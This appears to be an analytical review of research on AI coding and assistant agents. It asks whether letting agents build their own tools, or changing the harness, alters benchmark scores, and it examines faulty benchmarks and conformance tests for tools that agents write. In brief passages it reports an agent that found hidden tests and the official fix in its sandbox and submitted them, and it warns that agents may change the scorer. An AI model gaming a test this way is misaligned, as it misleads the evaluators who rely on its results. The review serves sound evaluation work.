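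The four comparisons aren't entirely independent. They share tasks and, more worryingly, Xia and colleagues took mini-SWE-agent's scores from published results instead of running it again. If the harness, the models or the machines had changed in the meantime, all four comparisons could be off in the same direction, and more tasks wouldn't reveal the problem.

The 50-task result deserves less weight. The encouraged agent solved seven more tasks than the plain one. If the encouragement had no effect, each task whose result changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as lopsided as eight gains and one loss would then occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as nine gains and two losses about 6.5% of the time. So the result passes the usual 5% threshold only if the encouraged agent failed at most one task that the plain agent solved. If these 50 results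 come from the same runs as the main table, the gain on the other 450 tasks was only 3.8 points. Also, 25 of the 50 tasks come from the web framework Django, so a search tool that suits Django's code could account for several of the successes.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Since then, OpenAI has found serious faults in both of the main benchmarks that Xia and colleagues used. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), its engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them, about 82, to be faulty. Some tests required details that the task never mentions, such as a function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. One of OpenAI's examples, a task from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug but tests for fixes to three. This task is among the 50 used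 in the experiment on reminders.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or details of the task description for some tasks, which means the models had seen those tasks in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

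A paired comparison avoids some of these problems. A task that no agent can pass counts as a failure in both conditions, so it favours neither, but it makes a real benefit look smaller. Without encouragement to make tools, Sonnet 4.5 failed 147 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. If these included all 82 faulty tasks, tools could have helped on only 65, and a net gain of 24 would be impressive. That is an extreme case, because models pass some faulty tasks, sometimes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

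Memorization probably shrinks the difference too, since a model that remembers the fix has little use for a search tool. The effect of overly lenient tests is harder to predict, because an incomplete fix could pass in either condition. OpenAI's reviewers thought such tests were the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro. So the faults cast more doubt on the size of the gain than on its direction.

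### Comparisons outside software

Two studies on other kinds of tasks come closer to testing the effect of allowing an agent to make tools, because in each study one version of the agent could use only the tools it was given.

In the older one, *DynaSaur*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024) built an agent on GPT-4o that acts by writing Python functions and can save them for later. They tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that may involve browsing the web or reading spreadsheets and images. People had given the agent a web browser, a file reader and a tool for answering questions about images. The scores below come from GAIA's 165 validation questions.

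| What the agent could use | Score |
|---|---|
| The supplied tools only | 35.15% |
| The supplied tools and functions it wrote itself | 38.79% |
| Both of these, plus a library of functions from earlier tasks | 41.82% |
| Its own functions and the library, without the supplied tools | 23.03% |

Writing its own functions raised the agent's score by 3.6 points, or six questions. Removing the supplied tools had a much larger effect, lowering the score of the agent with a library by almost 19 points.

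Nguyen and colleagues examined the 22 questions that the agent with a library got right and the agent with only the supplied tools got wrong. The two scores correspond to 69 and 58 correct answers, a net gain of 11, so the agent with a library must also have missed 11 questions that the other agent got right, assuming the 22 questions and the scores come from the same runs. The gain is 6.7 points, with a margin of error of 10.5 points if the pairing by question is ignored and 6.7 if it is used, which puts zero right at the edge of the paired interval.

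Nguyen and colleagues also used OpenAI's o1 model to help analyze why the more limited agent had failed. In 13 cases, it lacked a suitable tool or a supplied tool had returned nothing useful. In two, it hadn't followed the instructions, and in six it failed for other reasons, such as not finding the information online. These counts total 21, which is consistent with the percentages in the paper. More than a third of the gains therefore had no clear connection with tools. The study has no similar analysis of the 11 losses, which might have shown whether the self-made functions sometimes interfered.

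*CAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a sharper test, with 995 questions that each require a chain of lookups and calculations and come with tools for every step. A language model sorted the tools into those that need outside data, such as a film database, and those that are pure logic, such as a date calculator. Wang and colleagues ran the questions with all the tools, with the logical tools missing, and with the logical tools failing at random. Their agent, also called CAR, can write missing tools and revise its plan after a failure. They tested it with and without tool creation, using the model Qwen3-Plus.

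| | All tools present | Logical tools missing | Logical tools unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | 54.57% | 53.87% | 52.86% |
| CAR without tool creation | 50.45% | 50.05% | 49.96% |
| Difference in points | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Tool creation helped about as much when every tool was already available as when tools were missing. If it worked by filling gaps, it should have helped most when tools were missing. Wang and colleagues call tool creation theoretically redundant when every tool is available, and they credit CAR's advantage over the plain model in that condition to replanning. But in their own results, removing tool creation lowered performance by four points there too.

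CAR without tool creation lost only 0.4 points when the logical tools were removed, while the plain model lost 12.6, so the tools mattered in a simpler harness. Replanning seems to have made up for most of the loss, perhaps because many of the missing steps are easy to do without a tool. For example, one question asks for the number of different letters in the first name of a film director's mother. The agent needs a database to find that her name is Renée, but it can count the letters itself.

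Self-made tools may have fitted the questions better than the supplied ones, or writing code may have made the agent more careful. The differences could also be due to chance, since the unpaired margin of error on each is about 4.4 points. A benefit from tool creation doesn't show that the original toolset was missing anything.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Live-SWE-agent comparison with models from mid-2026 or later. In the closest study, from July 2026, Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computing tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks. They tested each agent in three setups: with its usual tools, with a shell but no file-editing tools, and with a single tool for running Python and Bash.

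With the single tool, both agents' success rates were within three percentage points of their rates with the cheapest alternative on both sets of tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Costs varied more, from 24.6% lower with the single tool to 14.4% higher, although the increase could be due to chance.

The agent could run code in all three conditions, so this comparison doesn't test tool-making. It does suggest that ready-made editing and browsing tools no longer affect whether these agents succeed. Many of the tools Live-SWE-agent built for itself served the same purposes, so with newer models their main benefit might be lower cost.

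Newer models may also make tools without much encouragement, which complicates the comparison. *CUAWright* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol working on OSWorld 2, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, in a harness with a workspace for saving files. The agent saved at least one piece of code in 84.8% of the tasks. In one task, which involved finding medical records among the files on a desktop, it wrote a script that combined all the images into one so that it could read them together. It saved 776 code files in total and ran 24.7% of them more than once. The rest may be closer to one-off commands than to tools.

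If the plain agent already behaves like this, encouraging it further might change nothing, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that tools don't help. Deleting saved scripts after each step would be a better test of their value. The evaluator should also check that the two conditions really differed. Yang and colleagues couldn't switch off Codex's patching tool, so they told the agent not to use it and searched the logs from one round of SWE-bench runs. The agent had still edited files that way seven times in one restricted condition and four times in the other, compared with 344 times in the unrestricted one. For tool-making, the equivalent check is to count how many scripts the agent saved and reused in each condition.

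A new comparison would also need more tasks than most have had. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% threshold, with one run per task in each condition, the number required is roughly

tasks = 7.84 × (share of tasks whose result changes − gain²) / gain²

If the true gain is five points and 15% of tasks change, as in the split of 50 and 26, detecting the gain takes about 460 tasks. If 22% change, which is the rate Bjarnason and colleagues' figures imply for simply rerunning an agent, it takes nearly 700. SWE-bench Verified has only about 420 tasks without the known faulty ones. Running each task several times in each condition partly makes up for the shortage, because averaging removes much of the disagreement caused by rerunning the agent.

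## When a fixed toolset understates an agent and when it does not

Making tools added roughly three to five points in most of those comparisons, but changing the whole harness can move a score by almost fifty. In most of the studies with large gaps, the agent could run code in both harnesses, so something other than a fixed toolset must explain the difference.

### A gap of 48 points with a shell on both sides

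Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks, several of them with more than one harness. They compared SWE-agent, which specialises in repairing software, with their own general harness on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Model | SWE-agent | General harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
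| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 |

The general harness offered Bash, Python, a file editor, web search, a browser and a vision model, and allowed 200 steps per task. An agent could have written scripts in either harness, so a fixed toolset can't explain the 48-point difference between them.

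The cause is unclear, because the published transcript analysis covers other benchmarks. The general harness seems to have suited OpenAI's models especially badly. The five OpenAI configurations lost 44 points on average, compared with 18 for the five Claude configurations. o3 used $586 of computing in the general harness without solving any tasks, so the OpenAI models weren't all giving up early.

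The same general harness did much better on GAIA, the set of general-assistant questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning scored 64.2% in it and 35.8% in a harness designed for web research. Claude Opus 4 did better in the research harness, scoring 57.6% compared with 30.3% in the general one. Which of these harnesses is better therefore depends on the model and the tasks.

Most of these results come from single runs. With 50 tasks, the 48-point difference for o4-mini has an unpaired margin of error of about 15 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. The 12-point difference for Opus 4.1 has a margin of about 19 points and could be due to chance.

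Even the format of a tool call can produce gaps of this kind. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness. On a database benchmark where the tools' functions and the scoring rule stayed the same, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Transcripts suggest that the original harness had often failed to parse actions the model wrote as plain text, whereas the new one used structured tool calls. Other scores fell, including DeepSeek-V3.2's, which dropped by 11 to 36 points on three sets of customer-service tasks. The exact sizes of these changes deserve little weight, because the new runs were compared with previously published scores and many of the models are old. Current models probably make fewer formatting errors, but an evaluator who sees a very low score should still check for them before drawing conclusions about ability.

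### One product, two different results

Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code appears in the evidence for both large and small effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor. The difference of 9.5 points is about twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in the standard harness. Its margin of error is about 5 points if both scores cover all 731 public tasks.

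In the comparison described earlier, METR found no such advantage on its own tasks. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in only about half of METR's resamples. For GPT-5, METR's Triframe harness beat Codex in about 85% of them, which is not statistically significant.

These harnesses are more similar than their reputations suggest. Like ReAct, Codex is a simple loop, but it has a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code can start sub-agents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, with instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

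METR doesn't list the tools in ReAct or Triframe, but both almost certainly include a shell. METR's guidelines treat the ability to run commands as a minimum, and METR describes the file editor as the main difference between Codex and ReAct. If both do include a shell, the comparison can't show how agents perform without one.

Token budgets don't explain the result either, since each model had the same budget in both harnesses, and rerunning Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens made little difference.

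METR acknowledges that its versions of the two products were still rough, and that extra prompting against giving up early might have improved them moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in Codex, although METR doubts that switching would more than double the time horizon. Both products are designed for a user who checks the work from time to time, but the tests had no such user. In one run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of a four-step plan in Claude Code, assessed its solution as not very good, and submitted it anyway, when a user might have told it to try again.

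A difference that isn't statistically significant could still matter, especially when measured as a time horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the length of a task lowers an agent's success rate by 10 points. A harness that adds 10 points at every length would then double the time horizon. On those numbers, a gain as large as the one on SWE-bench Pro would also roughly double it, and METR's comparison may not be precise enough to exclude smaller gains. For Opus 4.5, however, the estimate is centred almost exactly on no difference. METR's earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, found no major improvement either.

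### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is the quality of the harnesses that the products were compared with. METR chose harnesses that it had used for many evaluations, and it checked the runs for technical faults. There are no such assurances for the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard figures. The tasks may also matter, since Claude Code is built for work on real software projects, which is what SWE-bench Pro tests.

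GPT-5's results fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it scored 34 points lower in the general harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that its scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by up to 11 points between harnesses. METR's comparison showed no clear difference for GPT-5. The model was nominally the same each time, although its settings may have differed.

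Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that shows how much a poor harness can reduce an agent's performance. They tested three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice in each of three harnesses, with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal harness didn't retry failed tool calls, shorten old messages or check the agent's work. The middle one added retries and managed the conversation better. The full one also checked every step, detected repeated actions and could return the agent to an earlier state.

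| Model | Minimal | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

Going from the minimal harness to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points. The listed changes mostly helped the agent keep track of the task and recover from mistakes, and none gave it a new way to run code.

The paper concludes that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are similarly capable. Its experiment supports this only weakly, because the researchers chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and a minimal harness without features that most evaluators would include. With three models of very different ability and three decent harnesses, the model could easily matter more. The paper also counts six reversals in the models' ranking, but some depend on tiny differences, such as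 Kimi K2.6 beating GPT-5.4 in the middle harness by half a point, or one run in 200.

### The GAIA comparison

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) comes closer to varying only the harness. Starace ran five models on the 139 public questions in GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question in each of three harnesses. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, a planner divided up the work, an actor carried it out and a rater reviewed it. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out under a fresh prompt. Starace published the predictions and design before collecting the data.

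The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst harness. It excludes runs that failed because of a software bug in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Level 1, in points | Level 2, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 28-point difference is probably an overestimate, since the 84% excludes the roughly 18% of runs that didn't finish, mostly because of the fault. This assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others. Counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points, and the true figure is probably between the two.

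The harnesses also differed in their tools, contrary to the original plan. All three had Bash and Python, but ReAct also had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Those two helped Opus 4.7 by almost the same amount, even though they organise the work differently. Web search may therefore explain much of their difference from ReAct, although the experiment can't separate its effect from the benefit of planning.

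Comparing only the two harnesses with identical tools shows a smaller effect, but one that differences in tools can't explain. Writing a complete plan first helped Gemini at Level 2, where it scored 86.0%, compared with 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. The same approach hurt Haiku 4.5 at Level 1, where the model scored only 22.6%, clearly worse than in either other harness.

Subtracting the worst harness's score from the best harness's score also exaggerates small effects, because three harnesses would rarely score exactly the same even if the choice of harness had no effect. The 4- and 6-point gaps for GPT-5.5 could be mostly luck.

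Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this was true at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where the strongest had the largest difference. These results may not apply to ordinary use, because Starace turned off every model's reasoning mode to control costs. A model that can plan privately might gain less from a harness that makes it plan.

### When the harness does the model's work

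A harness can also overstate a weak model's ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark that the paper's authors built. The agent has to download every page of simulated trade records, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records.

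In the original harness, ordinary code did nearly everything, and the model only filled in a few details, such as which query to run. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Two very different open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, got the same score on every run of one task.

The scorer was also seriously flawed because it checked the submission's format and the agent's description of it but never compared the records with the true ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with well-organized documentation scored 0.648.

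*The Double Measurement Confound* therefore tests a version in which the model makes the decisions and submits the records itself. The new scorer uses F1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records that the agent found. If those shares are *P* and *R*, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If there are 120 true records and an agent submits 100, 90 of them correct, its precision (*P*) is 0.90, its recall (*R*) is 0.75, and its score is 0.82. The eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

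Neither repair was enough on its own. With the original harness and the new scorer, all seven models in a follow-up test still tied because the harness produced identical submissions for all of them. With the new harness and the old scorer, the models' failures lowered their scores too little to show the real differences between them.

The agent had only three tools: one to read the task, one to fetch a page and one to submit the results. Without the original harness's help, the model had to write out the whole cleaned set of records itself. According to the paper, the weakest scores, including the zeros, may therefore reflect failures at this copying as well as bad decisions. A shell might let a weak model save the records with a short script, but the experiment didn't include a shell. The repaired benchmark may therefore understate the weakest models, much as "read file" and "calculator"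 understated the agent in the till test.

An evaluator can give the model the tools to automate routine work without having the harness do that work. *The Double Measurement Confound* gives a condition for this: the harness must leave the model any decision that the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, the harness can remove duplicates if the benchmark is meant to measure only whether the agent chooses the right query, but not if it is meant to measure whether the agent notices duplicates.

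### Conditions that might lead to an understated score

A fixed toolset could be more likely to understate an agent's abilities under five conditions: the toolset can't run code, the task involves repeated or unusual operations, the task is long, the model is strong, and the budget is generous. No study discussed here varies all five, so the evidence for each comes from experiments with other aims.

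| Condition | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No way to run code | Shown on some tasks, but not a general rule | Python added 11 points on ARC-AGI-3; running code didn't help on SciCode |
| Repeated or unusual operations | Inferred | The token arithmetic of the till task; possibly the zeros on ComtradeBench |
| Long tasks | Inferred | Harness effects grew at GAIA's harder level, but METR found no clear effect on its tasks |
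| Strong model | Shown only at the bottom of the range | Encouragement to make tools badly hurt GPT-5-Nano; stronger models show no steady pattern |
| Generous budget | Inferred as a requirement; shown not to be enough | A tool has to repay its cost, but 32 million tokens didn't help Opus 4.5 in Claude Code |

Of the five, only the inability to run code comes close to defining the problem, and even that doesn't always lower the score. SciCode, one of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues ran, has 65 scientific programming problems. They tested models in one version where the model wrote its answer directly and another where it could first run Python and search Wikipedia. The nine model configurations tested both ways solved a total of 22 problems without tools and 19 with them. The best score was 9.2% in both versions, but different models achieved it, at a cost of $1.74 without tools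 and $111 with them.

Running code may still help with scientific programming. The Python tool refused to import some packages, and almost every run had at least one failed tool call, so an ordinary shell might have worked better. Still, the result is a reason not to add a fixed number of points to an agent's score because it couldn't run code.

The theoretical argument that a fixed toolset understates an agent is clearest for repeated work, but the till task that illustrates it uses invented numbers. A missing tool doesn't always matter, either. The CAR agent in the last section gained no more from making tools when some were missing than when it had them all. A missing tool matters when the work is too large or too exact for the model to do in text. Testing this would require varying the number of repetitions on otherwise identical tasks.

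Most of the evidence on task length and model strength comes from comparisons in which every agent had a shell, so it shows when harnesses matter rather than when tool-making does. All five models in the GAIA study had a larger difference at Level 2, although for Haiku 4.5 it grew by only a point. Level 2 questions are harder as well as longer, and the experiment can't separate the effects of difficulty and length. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Opus 4.1 lost less in the general harness than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but on GAIA's harder level the strongest Claude model had the largest difference.

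A larger budget doesn't help an agent that uses it badly. In the GAIA study, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 question, compared with 9 and 6 in the other harnesses, and usually scored lower. Kapoor and colleagues also found that raising a model's reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The budget is better seen as a limit on what tool-making can achieve, since a tool is worth building only if its benefit outweighs the budget used to make it.

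The evidence suggests that a fixed-toolset score is most likely to understate an agent when the agent can't run code and the task contains more repetitive or exact work than the model could do by hand within the budget. If the work is short and mostly requires judgement, adding a shell is less likely to change the score much. Both statements are inferences, but an evaluator can test them on their own tasks with little effort.

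### A check before trusting a fixed-toolset score

The following check takes about 60 extra runs and suits a benchmark with at least a few dozen failed tasks. An evaluator who might change the prompt or harness based on the results should use development tasks.

1. Write down the decisions that the score is supposed to measure, and confirm that the model makes them. Then run a simple script in place of the model. If it scores nearly as well as the models do, the harness is doing the work, and adding a shell won't fix the test.
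2. Read ten failed runs, looking for tool calls that the harness couldn't parse, lost messages and runs that stopped early. Repair these faults first, or the shell may get credit for avoiding them.
3. Choose 30 failed tasks at random. Run each one again with the fixed toolset, and once with a shell and permission to write scripts. Use the same budget both times.
4. Count the tasks that the agent solved only with the shell and those it solved only without it.
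5. Read the runs in which only the shell agent succeeded. Check that it did the task rather than finding the answer or changing the scorer, and note whether it built a tool or just typed a few commands.

Repeating the fixed-toolset runs is essential because some failures are bad luck. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of the 30 tasks with either toolset. It would solve about six with the shell, and without the repeated runs, the shell would seem to be the reason. The repeated fixed-toolset runs would also produce about six successes, showing that the shell had made no difference.

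If an agent solves six tasks with a shell that it fails with the fixed toolset, and fails none with the shell that it solves with the fixed toolset, a split that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. That is good reason to run the whole benchmark with a shell. If the results are mixed, such as five gains and three losses, more tasks are needed.

If the agent still fails all 30 tasks with the shell, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the shell would turn no more than about 10% of the failures into successes. For an agent that scored 40% with the fixed toolset, this means the score is probably no more than about six points too low. This limit applies only to the shell, prompt and budget tested, so it doesn't cover a user who spends weeks building a harness for the job.

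## Testing the tools an agent builds

The outcome of a run doesn't show whether a tool the agent built works, so the evaluator has to test the tool separately. An agent might succeed with a shell, fail without one and leave a decoder in its folder. The decoder could still misread kinds of record that don't occur in these 200 files, or the agent could have abandoned it and found the total with a command typed at the end. An agent with a perfect decoder can also fail the task, for example by submitting the total in cents when the task asked for dollars.

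### A conformance test for the till decoder

A conformance test runs a tool the agent built on inputs the agent never saw and compares the results with known answers. In an invented example, a shop's till stores each amount as a four-byte number of cents, lowest byte first, with refunds as negative numbers. The agent studies one file, from a quiet day with small sales. The last two bytes of every amount in that file are zero, so the agent assumes they are padding and writes a decoder that reads only the first two.

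Two bytes can hold numbers up to 65,535, so the decoder correctly reads any sale up to $655.35. It reads a $700 sale as $44.64 and a $5 refund as a sale of $650.36.

| File | Correct result | Decoder's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the agent studied | $19.75 | $19.75 | Pass |
| Hidden: another quiet day | $31.40 | $31.40 | Pass |
| Hidden: sales of $10 and $700 | $710.00 | $54.64 | Fail |
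| Hidden: a $20 sale and a $5 refund | $15.00 | $670.36 | Fail |
| Hidden: a day with no sales | $0.00 | Crashes | Fail |
| Hidden: a file cut off halfway | An error message | $8.50 | Fail |

The decoder passes one of the five hidden files. The agent would still report the correct total if none of the task's 200 files contained a large sale, a refund, an empty day or any damage.

A handful of hidden files can't establish that a tool is reliable, either. If a tool passes all of *n* randomly chosen files, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

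limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool handles all 11 randomly chosen files correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 24%. With about 60 files and no failures, the bound falls to 5%. Random files may also miss rare cases such as refunds, so it is worth adding edge cases by hand and reporting the two sets of results separately.

Calling a program that the agent designed is awkward because its interface may not match the evaluator's test. For example, the agent's decoder may take a file name and print dollars, while the test supplies raw bytes and checks for cents. Every hidden file would then fail, even if the decoding were perfect. The evaluator could tell the agent in advance which function name, inputs and units the test uses, but that would reveal that a tool is worth building and that the amounts are in cents. Such hints can raise scores. In *Built on Broken Assumptions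 (BOBA)* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher when they could see the tests for earlier requests, partly because those tests revealed names and conventions that later work relied on.

A better option is to write an adapter after the run, a few lines of code that translate between the test's format and the tool's without doing any decoding. The evaluator then uses the adapter to run the tool again on the file that the agent had already decoded correctly. If the tool now gets that file wrong, the error is probably in the adapter.

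The hidden files need to stay out of the agent's sandbox, like any other answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that found the hidden tests and the official fix in its container during a SWE-bench Pro task, and submitted the fix.

### Tool-Genesis

Xia, Hu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Live-SWE-agent, applied this kind of test on a large scale in *Tool-Genesis* (March 2026). They collected 86 working servers that offer a total of 508 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The benchmark adds 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests. Each unit test calls one tool with set inputs and compares the output with an expected one.

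The model under test receives a description of what users need. It has to decide which tools to offer, what to call them and what inputs they should take, and then write the code. Xia and colleagues score the result at four levels:

1. Does it run? A program checks the format of the tool list and tries to start the server three times.
2. Does the interface match? A program pairs the generated tools with the reference tools by comparing their names and inputs, and calculates an F1 score from the matches. The pairing is one to one, so a sensible design that merges two reference tools into one loses points.
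3. Does it pass hidden tests? There is a standard set of tests and a harder set that adds boundary cases and invalid inputs.
4. Does it help? A fixed solver, the small model Qwen3-14B, attempts the tasks with the generated tools and again with the reference tools. A language model judges both attempts.

Comparing the generated tools with reference tools helps to locate the cause of a failure. If the solver fails with both sets, the generated tools may not be the cause. Using the same solver throughout also prevents a model's skill at solving problems from hiding flaws in the tools it builds. However, Qwen3-14B is a weak solver, and a stronger model might have worked around some of the clumsy tools it failed with.

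Each model built its tools under two conditions. In the one-shot condition, it wrote everything in a single pass. In the repair condition, it had up to ten steps to run its code, see the errors and fix them. Each cell below gives the one-shot score followed by the score with repair.

| Model | Server starts | Interface match | Standard tests | Harder tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
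| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 → 0.941 | 0.688 → 0.867 | 0.281 → 0.421 | 0.161 → 0.246 | 0.372 → 0.604 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.372 → 0.976 | 0.342 → 0.898 | 0.144 → 0.389 | 0.087 → 0.235 | 0.215 → 0.585 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.140 → 0.977 | 0.116 → 0.912 | 0.084 → 0.448 | 0.037 → 0.255 | 0.103 → 0.581 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.282 → 0.892 | 0.258 → 0.801 | 0.176 → 0.317 | 0.078 → 0.179 | 0.178 → 0.495 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.333 → 0.971 | 0.320 → 0.722 | 0.143 → 0.363 | 0.108 → 0.212 | 0.287 → 0.472 |
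| GPT-4.1 | 0.738 → 0.756 | 0.675 → 0.691 | 0.261 → 0.288 | 0.129 → 0.145 | 0.330 → 0.433 |

These figures come from the paper's main results table, and some of them differ from those in its text. In the text, Gemini 3 Flash rises to 0.726 on the harder tests (0.255 in the table) and Qwen3-235B rises to 0.622 in task success (0.472 in the table). The text also ranks Qwen3-32B above Qwen3-235B in one shot and below it with repair, while the table shows the reverse. The table's caption describes its metrics as the latest, so the text probably describes an older version of the results.

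Much of the improvement came from getting the server to start. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of successful starts rose sevenfold and the score on the standard tests rose about fivefold. If servers that didn't start scored zero on the tests, those that did start scored no better on average after repair than before. GPT-5.1's test score rose by half while its share of successful starts rose by a quarter, so it seems to have fixed some of its tools' logic too. After repair, its tools still earned well under half the available credit on the standard tests.

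That credit is also easier to earn than the term "unit test" suggests, because neither half of a test's score requires the values to be correct. Half depends on whether the output has the right field names and structure, and half on how similar its text is to the expected text, as measured by another small model. A till decoder that returned a "total" of 5464 instead of 71000 would get full marks for structure and probably most of the marks for similarity. For a tool that handles money, comparing the values exactly would be a far better test.

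The task success column needs some caution as well. Xia and colleagues describe it as the usefulness of the generated tools relative to the reference tools. With *g* as the judge's score for the generated tools and *r* for the reference tools, the formula in the paper is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

success = (1 − r) / (1 − g)

If the reference tools scored 0.9 and the generated ones 0.6, this formula gives 0.25, whereas dividing 0.6 by 0.9 gives 0.67. If the reference tools scored 1, the result would be zero however good the generated tools were. The formula may well be a misprint. Either way, GPT-5.1's 0.604 doesn't necessarily mean that the solver completed 60% of its tasks, so it is safer to use the column to rank models than to read it as a completion rate.

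### EvolveTool-Bench

Tool-Genesis tests tools that agents are directly asked to build, while EvolveTool-Bench examines the tools they make while working on other tasks. EvolveTool-Bench dates from April 2026, and its paper has since changed title. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) describe sessions of 11 tasks during which the agent keeps its tools. Three tasks need only the supplied tools, and two need a tool that is missing. Two variants then let the agent reuse what it made, one task combines several capabilities, one returns to an earlier job to check that it still works, and two contain edge cases. Many of the tasks, such as decoding made-up binary formats, resemble the till task.

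The study ran Claude Haiku 4.5 under five protocols, three times each on eight sessions. Three of the protocols imitate earlier systems, including CREATOR from 2023, but are not faithful copies. In a separate run of the three protocols that make code, the study saved every tool and reran it on 10 to 22 hidden inputs.

| Protocol | What the agent does | Tasks passed | Tools replayed | Tools scoring zero |
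|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | Writes a function and keeps it without checking | 35.8% | 119 | 119 |
| No-Evolution | Uses only the supplied tools | 33.7% | None | None |
| EvoSkill-style | Keeps written advice instead of code | 33.2% | None | None |
| ToolMaker-style | Diagnoses faults and rewrites | 29.2% | 19 | 19 |
| CREATOR-style | Decides whether it needs a tool, then writes one | 28.7% | 84 | 77 |

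The experiment found no detectable difference in task success between the protocols. With 51 gradable tasks in each pass, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 13 points, and the largest difference among the planned comparisons was 7.1. The conformance results look much more dramatic, with 215 of the 222 tools wrong on every hidden input, but hand-written reference implementations scoring 1.00 on all 16 sets of tests.

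Kaliyev and Maryanskyy think the agents wrote tools that fitted the example in front of them, and that the tools passed because the tasks stayed close to those examples. In one such case, a run with a Sonnet model, the session's success rate was 95%, but its main decoder failed all 12 hidden inputs. The Haiku results may have a simpler explanation. The agent under No-Evolution made no tools and passed about as many tasks as the others, so the successes may not have depended on self-made tools.

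### What the zeros mean

The zeros would mean much less if the replay had called the tools wrongly. Haiku chose its own function names, inputs and output formats, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy don't explain how they matched these to the tests. The reference implementations scored perfectly, but whoever wrote them presumably knew what format the tests expected. Their scores show that a tool with the right interface can pass, but not whether a correct tool with a different interface would.

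There is some evidence that the matching worked. Seven CREATOR-style tools scored above zero, and a record validator scored 1.00 in all three repeats, so the replay could call at least some of the generated tools. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also point out that the tools handled about half of the awkward inputs without crashing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the Sonnet-written tools printed in the paper catch their own errors and return a message or a default value. Such a tool might count as not crashing even if the test had passed it the wrong kind of input.

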